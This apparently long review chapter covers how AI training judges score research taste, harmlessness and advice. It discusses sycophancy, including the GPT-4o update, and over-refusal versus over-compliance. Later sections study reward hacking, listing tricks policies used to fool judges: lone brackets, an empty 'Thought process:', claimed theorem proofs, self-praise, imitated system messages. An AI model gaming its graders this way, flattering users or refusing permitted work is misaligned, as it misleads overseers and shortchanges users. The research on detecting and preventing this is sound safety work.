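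Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After the discussion, agreement was 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence.

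To obtain clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least 2 points, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. All the other leading models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models of the time at agentic tasks. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

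Noise in the labels explains only part of the gap. Suppose that each pair has a consensus choice, and that a label and a second researcher's opinion each match it independently with probability $a$. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.77$$

which gives $a \approx 0.87$. A perfect judge of the consensus would then score 87% on these labels. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it found the consensus choice in about 64% of pairs.

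Fable 5 also erred more often on pairs of proposals written for the same research question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions, which, together with its overall score, implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs. Guessing would get about nine right. The instructions told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but 42% of the models' explanations for same-question pairs suggested that the question had driven the choice, compared with 5% for other pairs. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

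This looks like a habit learned on other tasks that does harm here. In maths or instruction following, an answer to a different question is wrong, so training on checks would reward a judge for insisting that responses answer the question asked. Baig and colleagues did not test where the habit came from, and 18 pairs is a small sample. But if the explanation is right, training on known answers can carry over to other tasks and still make a judge worse at them.

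Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped only some of them. The explanations show that models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is a shortcut for predicting labels, much like choosing the longer story.

*TASTE* measures agreement with people, who may be wrong. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. The published schedule supports the estimate, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals. With more time, the researchers might have judged some proposals differently. None of the models was trained as a judge the way Kimi K2's critic was, so the benchmark doesn't test that method directly. It does show that a model can be very good at tasks with known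 answers without being very good at predicting what experts will prefer.

Results are very different when experiments can settle who had the better judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out, so programming skill made little difference. Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match a human expert's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human run.

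The two benchmarks test different skills. *TasteVal* gives the model a problem and lets it learn from each experiment before it chooses the next, while *TASTE* requires it to decide which problem is worth working on before anyone has done an experiment. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models that Baig and colleagues tested. Still, the contrast suggests that some of what people call taste is the ability to predict results, and a developer can train a judge on that wherever the results eventually become available. For the tenant's letter, the result would be whether the tenant kept both the flat and the job. It would arrive months after training required a choice between sixteen drafts, and it would depend on the landlord at least as much as on the letter.

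## Harmlessness and personal advice

A reply does good or harm only after someone acts on it, which is usually too late for training. The user's intent is also often hidden, and a paragraph about painkiller doses that helps a nurse could help someone else die by suicide. Developers therefore check what they can observe: whether the model refused, whether the reply contains anything on a predefined list, and what an agent did with its tools.

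### What a check can establish about harm

A program can search a reply for "I can't help with that", but a reply can contain those words and still comply. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the judge. The harm that WildGuard confidently missed, as judged by gpt-oss-120b, rose in both runs, though the rise was statistically significant in only one. Most of the replies behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels refusal and harm separately, because a reply that doesn't refuse has not necessarily complied.

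Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a finer classification, in which a reply may answer the request, refuse it, ask for clarification, or *pivot*, which means helping with something else, such as preventing the harm. Three people classified each of 600 replies. Their agreement was 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.8 when refusing and pivoting counted as one category. A language model matched the majority's labels about as well. People can therefore mostly agree on whether a model did what the user asked, but judging this still requires reading the reply. Knowing whether the model did what the user asked also doesn't establish whether the reply was harmful. Reflection counts every answer to a harmful request as a failure, even one that leaves out the dangerous details.

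A program can easily search text for items on a list of forbidden content, but such lists are easy to misapply. For example, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes harmless test requests that mention morphine in a chemistry course or the liquidation of assets in venture capital. Content that is generally useful may also be wrong for a particular user. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe annotators who preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help a user in another country. A program could find the number in a reply, but it would also need to know where the user lives to check whether the number is useful.

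An agent's actions leave firmer evidence. If an agent must not send email without approval, a judge can check the log to see whether it did, however the agent describes its own work. For such tasks, Reflection gives its training judge the unsafe action along with the conversation, so the judge has something definite to base its verdict on. But checking the log only catches actions that someone thought to forbid. For example, an agent with permission to write to a tenant's landlord could still mention that the tenant has just lost a job.

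### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, broke harmlessness into small questions. Their method works as follows:

1. Researchers write short statements about a reply, called *propositions*, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses", "is judgmental" and "complies".
2. They decide which combinations are best for each type of request. If a user asks for help with a crime, a brief apology and refusal ranks highest, a refusal that scolds the user ranks lower, and compliance ranks lowest. For a harmless request, a helpful answer ranks highest.
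3. A language model, the grader, answers yes or no to each proposition. Its probability of answering yes becomes a number $\phi_i$.
4. A weighted sum of these numbers is added to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

For a prompt $p$ and a reply $c$, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p, c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p, c) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(p, c)$$

Despite the name, these are rubric criteria rather than checks in the sense used here, because a language model decides whether each proposition holds. They are still much narrower than "is this reply harmless?", and OpenAI's largest grader answered them correctly 93.6% of the time on 518 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand. The smallest grader was correct 43.8% of the time. Smaller graders led to more needless refusals but about the same amount of unsafe content.

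Summing the scores still requires choosing their weights. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on synthetic replies, four for each of about 6,700 prompts, so that a better reply would score at least 1 point higher than a worse one. For example, if the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 2 points and a harmful answer 5, the rules must raise the refusal's relative score by at least 4 points. This is a practical way to choose the weights before training, but the policy may later produce harmful answers that the helpfulness model scores higher than any reply in the synthetic set.

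They compared three models of about GPT-4's size. One trained on helpfulness alone, another also learned from human safety ratings, and the last used the rules. Researchers from the team then judged the replies without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
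| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The paper prefers the rules because they score best on a measure that weighs safety and usefulness equally. A developer might instead prefer the model with human ratings, which comes out ahead on the table's two error rates if an unsafe reply counts as more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from another company, also scored that model safest on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, at 98.8%, compared with 95.2% for the rules and 85.7% for helpfulness alone.

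### Scoring what the reply gives away

By 2025 OpenAI had moved away from rewarding refusals for their own sake. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition, the first of which reads like an engineering exercise and the second of which sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second, so anyone who got the refusal could have reworded the question.

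For GPT-5, OpenAI instead scored the reply itself with two reward models, one for safety, $s$, and one for helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A reply can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. These invented scores show how the incentive works:

| Reply to a risky request | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
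| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General answer with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The product blocks serious violations, as a gate would, but because $s$ is graded, a very helpful reply can make up for a minor violation. Something like this may have happened in OpenAI's controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new method gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illegal activity, and Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

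Outside reviewers then compared the two models on up to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, using their own ideas of safety. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. These judgments are better evidence than the paper's automatic helpfulness scores, which rose by more than a point out of 4 on malicious requests. That scale gave a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition, so a model that learned to add safe alternatives would gain almost automatically.

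Neither factor in this reward is a check, because language models estimate both.

### Too many refusals, or too much help

A policy can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. The policy from the first OpenAI run with human ratings did this, refusing every harmless request in the test. The annotators had rated plenty of good refusals of harmful requests but too few bad refusals of harmless ones, so the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety data made up only 1% of that reward model's training set. The researchers fixed the problem by adding refusals of harmless requests as bad examples.

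Training on helpfulness alone has the opposite effect, as results on the 790 unsafe prompts showed. Most developers now reward both behaviours and have to choose a balance between them. Reflection's safety training used one harmless request for every five harmful ones. During reinforcement learning, correct handling of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage merged this model's behaviour with that of a more capable one, which lowered the first figure by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. Together, the two stages left the handling of harmful requests about 3.5% better and compliance with harmless ones about 1.6% worse. The uneven mix of prompts may explain the changes during reinforcement learning, since Mu and colleagues found a clear tradeoff when they varied this ratio, but Reflection doesn't report testing this.

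The finished model, Beam, did well on clear cases and less well near the boundary:

| Request | Desired response | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer or ask for clarification | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but acceptable | Answer or ask for clarification | 70.8% |
| Harmful but ambiguous or innocent-sounding | Refuse or pivot | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or pivot | 94.7% |

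Models from the same company can err in different directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that they made few needless refusals but gave somewhat more undesirable replies to harmful requests than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. But the tradeoff isn't fixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has both a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. When Reflection trained a model five times larger on the same data, needless refusals fell by almost half, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

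Reported refusal rates also depend heavily on who chooses the requests. Anthropic said Claude Fable 5 very rarely refused requests needlessly on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that the same model refused nearly all of the company's questions on biology and cybersecurity, where Anthropic had added extra safeguards.

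### Why prompts work better in pairs

Suppose a model gets two requests about locks. In one, the landlord has locked the tenant out and the tenant wants to get back in. In the other, the user wants to get into a neighbour's flat unnoticed. A model passes only if it helps the tenant and refuses the would-be burglar. If it refuses harmful requests with probability $a$ and harmless ones with probability $b$, independently, it passes a share

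$$a\,(1 - b)$$

of such pairs. Refusing everything scores 0, and so does refusing nothing. A model that ignores the request and refuses half the time scores 25%, the most that random refusal can achieve.

Pairs also expose a shortcut that a separate set of everyday harmless requests would miss. A model that refuses any request that mentions getting past a lock would pass a test of burglary questions and recipe requests, but it would fail every pair like this one. According to *Membrane* (2026), pairing harmful prompts with similar harmless ones is now the established way to test for over-refusal.

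The harmless half has to consist of prompts close to the boundary. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refuse requests with an obviously protective purpose, such as explaining how to prevent an attack, but refused 18% to 20% of more ambiguous ones. Experiments by Lee and colleagues show that testing only on easier harmless prompts can miss a large rise in refusals. In one condition, they used a commercial safety judge called Jev and sent its uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini. On the harmless prompts of XSTest, a well-known set that includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, Llama refused 8.0% before training, and 8.0% and 5.2% after two training runs. On OR-Bench-Hard, a harder set of harmless prompts, refusals rose from 28.7% to 49.7% and 39.3%.

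Training on similar prompts also helps. The pairs in *Safety for Whom?* keep the same event or institution but change what the user wants, for example from an explanation to an argument in its favour. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced needless refusals, while the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed high. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmless phrases from harmful prompts and built new harmless requests around them. Llama 2 refused many harmless requests after training with general-purpose harmless examples, but far fewer after training with these matched ones.

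Under GRPO, training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts can't fix a policy that already refuses everything, because its responses to each prompt all get the same reward and provide no training signal. Developers have to include the harmless prompts before the policy reaches that point.

A pair also needs a good reason for treating its prompts differently. OpenAI's two firework questions asked for the same information, so labelling one harmless and the other harmful would have rewarded o3 for responding to their tone. The right response can also depend on context outside the prompt, such as who sent it. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a more cautious refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk.

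### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Advice can do harm without containing anything forbidden. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation for the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

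Changing the weights in a summed reward can make a flattering reply outscore an honest one, even without adding a new kind of signal. Suppose the main signal scores the honest reply 0.3 higher, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If user ratings have 0.4 times the weight of the main signal, the honest reply leads by 0.1. At 0.8 times, the flattering reply leads by 0.1. OpenAI has not published its weights or an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

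Before release, scores on OpenAI's evaluation sets were generally positive, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the user test partly measured the same approval that the new reward encouraged, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to seek approval. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive.

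Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain models early and give feedback. These changes add no check to the training reward, but a sycophancy test outside training can reveal a problem that the reward encourages.

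### Changing the user's opinion

The most useful tests of sycophancy keep the question the same and change what the user seems to believe. Suppose two tenants describe the same situation, but one adds "I think I should fight this" and the other adds "I think I should just move out". If the model endorses each tenant's plan, it has probably adapted its advice to the tenant's opinion. Like other consistency tests, this one doesn't require anyone to know which plan is right.

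Researchers use several versions of this idea. One test described in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) asks for feedback on the same piece of work while the user claims to like it, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. For debates without a correct answer, *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) counts how many turns of pressure it takes to change a model's position and how often the position changes. In the simplest version, the user just asks "Are you sure?" An experiment cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that this question changed 46% of answers on classification tasks, averaged over ten models.

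A model can be right to change its answer when a user disagrees, because the user may be correct. For this reason, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on *regressive* changes, from a correct answer to a wrong one. *PARROT* (2025) describes a study of maths and medical questions in which models gave way to users in about 58% of cases, but mostly by changing wrong answers to correct ones. Without an answer key, one option is to judge the user's claim first. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test that labels whether each claim is valid, so that a model isn't penalised for agreeing with a user who is right.

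Matching a user's opinion once also proves little, since the model might have given the same answer anyway. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses political questions from 141 conservative and 159 liberal user profiles. A model that always gave the liberal answer would agree with about 53% of these users, so only a rate well above that would suggest the model was adapting its answers to the user.

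These tests catch advice that changes with the user, but a model could pass by giving everyone the same vague reply or by praising every user equally. Another benchmark, ELEPHANT, tests for this in open-ended advice by checking whether the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. A language model scores all three, so the result again depends on a judge. No single test is enough, because results on different sycophancy tests correlate only weakly, below 0.3 in a benchmark that *PARROT* describes. Phrasing the user's view as a question instead of a statement can also change the measured sycophancy considerably.

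Sycophancy persisted after 2025. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and found sycophancy on average in all 30 tasks, with no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time. Making a model less sycophantic risks making it too discouraging. Anthropic reports much less sycophancy in Sonnet 5, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses.

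### What a program can check in health advice

A program can check some facts in health advice against a reference. For example, a reply might recommend two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol every four hours. Each dose is normal, but six doses in a day come to 6 g, and the usual adult maximum is 4 g. A program can calculate the daily total and compare it with the limit. It can also look up whether a recommended drug conflicts with one that the user mentioned, such as ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. However, a language model usually has to extract the drug and the dose first, and it may misread them. The check also misses any paracetamol in a cold remedy that the user doesn't mention.

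A developer can partly check urgent referral by listing warning signs, such as a sudden, very severe headache, and testing whether the reply tells the user to get emergency help. If this is the only test, the policy can pass by sending everyone to hospital, much as the medical policy trained by Mahmoud and colleagues earned credit with routine disclaimers. It would also help to test pairs of cases here. If one user describes the sudden headache and another describes a mild one after a day at a screen, the policy passes only if it sends the first user to hospital and not the second.

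The rest depends on judgment, and judges seem to have particular trouble with it. Jev, the safety judge in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, estimates the probability that a reply is harmful. On one labelled set, it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies, and none of its confident errors were false alarms. When the researchers computed the reward from the probability itself, the harm that Jev confidently missed fell in all 11 runs, according to their main reference judge. When they rounded the probability to a yes or no, that harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. With rounding, a reply that Jev rated 49% likely to be harmful earned as much as one it rated 1% likely, so the reward did not favour the safer reply.

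The rise was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 points. A second reference judge found no significant change on those prompts, so the result is suggestive at best. People also found these cases hard, and two annotators who labelled 200 replies from other runs agreed only slightly more often than chance. Jev had confidently passed ten replies that were finally labelled harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them.

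Suppose the tenant hasn't slept since the notice arrived and asks whether it is safe to double their dose of sleeping tablets. A program can compare the doubled dose with the maximum, but it can't tell whether the tenant mainly needs advice about sleep, help with the eviction, or someone to ask whether they are thinking of harming themselves.

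## Predicting, blocking and detecting exploits

A judge can have many weaknesses, but in a given training run a policy usually exploits only one or two of them. A developer who could predict which ones could fix those first. Otherwise the developer has to detect the exploit after it begins, preferably before it spoils the policy.

### How many chances a trick gets

It isn't enough to know which tricks fool a judge. Huang and colleagues' policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier but not the original model, although that model was easy to fool too. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that GRPO can reinforce a trick only if the policy happens to try it and the judge then accepts it. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that use the trick before training, $a$ the judge's false-positive rate on that trick, and $N$ the number of answers sampled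 per training step. The trick's *exposure* is

$$N\,p\,a$$

which is the number of times per step that the trick should earn a reward at the start of training.

The researchers tested this on maths problems with whole-number answers. The judge received the correct answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it. A program made the same comparison to record the judge's mistakes, but its results were not used in the reward, and the policy had no access to the answer key. The researchers looked for 14 known tricks, such as a lone opening curly bracket or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Even Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge released in 2026, accepted the bracket as correct on 84.7% of problems.

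The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, used these tricks by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so a trick that was common in one version was rare in another. Controlling how often the policy used each trick let them test whether that frequency affects what it later exploits. But the design can't show how such habits arise without planting.

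The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps with seven judges, including three control runs without planted tricks. For each trick, tests measured the share of answers that used it and won the judge's approval despite being wrong. A trick counted as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the trick that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six, and was the trick the policy had tried most often in two.

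Six further runs had only two planted tricks each, chosen so that the policy tried one more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The trick with the higher exposure won in all six. These are two of the runs, both with the same judge:

| Run | Trick | Share of answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
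| 1 | Says theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Says theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | Imitates a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure also roughly predicted when a trick would be exploited. In the main runs, a trick had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it counted as exploited, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps needed to reach that point. No trick with a starting exposure below 1.92 became exploited.

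All the exploitation in the main runs was on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. If a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group earn the reward, each of those answers has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and about 65% on easy ones, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. An accepted trick therefore moves the policy much more when honest attempts usually fail. Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources.

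Estimating exposure for the tenant's letter would take more work. A developer could count how many early drafts contain self-praise, then add the same praise to weak drafts and measure how much the judge's scores rise. Lyu and colleagues tested only judges that accept or reject an answer, so nobody knows how well the prediction would hold for graded scores. Developers can also measure only the tricks they think of, and a larger policy may find others.

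### Blocking one trick at a time

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected any answer consisting mainly of one trick, whatever the judge's verdict. The policy still ended up exploiting the judge in all four runs.

In two of them, the researchers blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often. The policy had been exploiting a different trick, and it still exploited that one first. In the other two, they blocked the trick that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

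Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In the run where exposure was wrong, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of all the policy's initial answers, so the policy had little to gain from the trick.

A developer who patches the most obvious weakness may therefore achieve nothing, and even the right patch may stop the exploitation only briefly. But the policy in this experiment could easily find a replacement because it had learned 14 tricks before training began. A patch might last if the judge had fewer weaknesses. The bracket was essentially the only trick that worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the policy version that seldom wrote it never exploited this judge.

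Policies also switched tricks even when no rule blocked the first one. In three of the six runs with two planted tricks, the second trick replaced the first after 10, 20 and 130 steps. In one pair, the judge accepted the bracket 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. The policy found the bracket first because it wrote brackets more often. Once nearly every answer was a bracket, the average reward was about 0.69, so "Thought process:" earned more than the average. The false-positive rate therefore matters more later in training, provided the policy still occasionally tries the other trick. After each patch, a developer would have to measure exposure again on the current policy.

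### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which doesn't need a list of known tricks. They observe that many criteria in a large rubric collection are generic, such as "well organised", and recur across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a neat list can earn credit for this criterion wherever it appears. At each training step, the method therefore leaves out a random share $f$ of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all sixteen answers to a prompt so that their rewards are comparable. The judge still marks the whole rubric in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

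Suppose letter A beats the group's average by 1 point on each of ten criteria, while letter B beats it by 10 points on a single criterion that it satisfies with a trick. With the full rubric, both lead by 10 points. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both lead by 5 points on average, but B's lead is always either 10 or 0, while A's usually stays between 3 and 7. In general, if an answer leads by $d_k$ weighted points on criterion $k$, the variance of its lead is

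$$f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

which is large when the lead depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows broad improvement, though they offer this only as an intuition. The trick's average payoff relative to honest work doesn't change.

The table shows the reference judge's scores with the full rubric, averaged over steps 400 to 600, for three sizes of Qwen3 policy:

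| Policy | Health, none hidden | 30% | 50% | Science, none hidden | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed a policy's best score. It helped by slowing the decline afterwards, though it did not stop the exploit. In the science run with the largest policy, the reference score fell from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden.

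Nearly all these figures come from single runs. In one of the few repeats, Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter health policy with 50% dropout and it scored 23.1, compared with 26.2 in the first run and about the same as without dropout. The small gains in health could therefore be due to chance, though the seven-point gain in science is less likely to be.

Hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower health score than hiding none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differed. This lowered the health score to 27.0, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

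Rubrics often repeat a requirement. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an even chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons reported. The largest gain was again for the 4-billion-parameter health policy, although ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher there in an earlier pair of runs.

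Dropout is unlikely to help much against a trick that sways the judge on every criterion at once, such as a note telling the judge that the answer is excellent, because the trick raises the score whichever criteria remain. Dropout also cannot add a criterion missing from the original rubric.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking begins

In real training, nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit its judge, so it is difficult to test a method for detecting it. Wang and colleagues, whose breakdown of a judge's score into quality, bias and noise appeared earlier, built an environment called CHERRL in which the bias is known. One judge scores the answer against a rubric, and a second looks for a planted feature. The reward is

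$$J_{\text{biased}} = J + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. Because the researchers record $J$ separately, they can watch the two scores move apart.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases on two sets of prompts, one about following instructions and one about health. The biases favoured particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise or a fixed layout. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and prompt set. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the share of high-scoring answers with the favoured feature and the gap between the scores both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

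They also measured how the feature related to answer quality during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The *odds ratio* divides the odds that a good answer has the feature by the odds that a poor answer has it. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
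| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both sets of prompts, the policy found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was more closely associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the policy picking up features that accompany better answers as it learns to write them, which earns it the bonus more often. Self-praise was more typical of poor answers, so learning to write better ones discouraged it for hundreds of steps.

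There are only six runs, and the highest ratios are barely above 1, so the evidence that an association with poor work delays an exploit is stronger than the evidence that an association with good work makes it appear earlier. How often the policy used each feature at the start probably mattered too, as exposure would predict. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy ignored the other two biases because it rarely produced the features that would have earned the bonus.

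If the explanation is right, the earliest exploits will often be the hardest to block with a rule. A good letter to a frightened tenant contains some reassurance, and a policy trained against a judge that overrates reassurance will learn to add more. A program that penalised every reassuring phrase would also penalise good letters.

Exploits usually spread quickly once they had begun, but the fixed layout did not. Qwen3-4B produced that layout only 66% of the time even when told to use it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the layout spread.

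Only some tests showed the damage. Training on the health prompts raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy that had learned self-praise from the instruction prompts scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5. The Arena-Hard judge may have favored some of the same features as the judge with the planted bias.

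### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues then used the six known starting points to test a detector, an agent that receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from each step, but not the separate scores or the planted bias. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, and counts how often the suspected feature appears at different steps. It then looks more closely at the period when the count rose.

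They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that read three answers and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 steps:

| Detector | Total error over the runs it flagged | Exploits missed | Approximate cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 0 of 6 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 steps | 0 of 6 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 steps | 0 of 6 | $1.56 |
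| Simple monitor, Qwen3.5-plus | 217 steps | 3 of 6 | $0.003 |

The agent's errors totaled 120 steps, with 82 from the run with the fixed layout and 38 from the other five runs combined. The fixed layout spread so gradually that its measured start ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on which of the 12 threshold combinations was used.

The simple monitor probably failed because it looked at each step alone. An answer that ends by inviting further questions seems friendly, and the ending is suspicious only when nearly every answer has it. Showing the monitor the scores did not help. A log-reading agent can make a similar mistake if it searches badly. In an early trial with another model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and put the start of an exploit at step 631 instead of 116.

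The agent could also date an exploit correctly but misidentify it. A version that used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B dated the self-praise exploit on health prompts to within one step, but described it as a formatting template. A developer who acted on that description would have blocked the wrong behavior. The policy had exploited a planted bias in every run used for the comparison, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm during training without an exploit.

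### Trip wires

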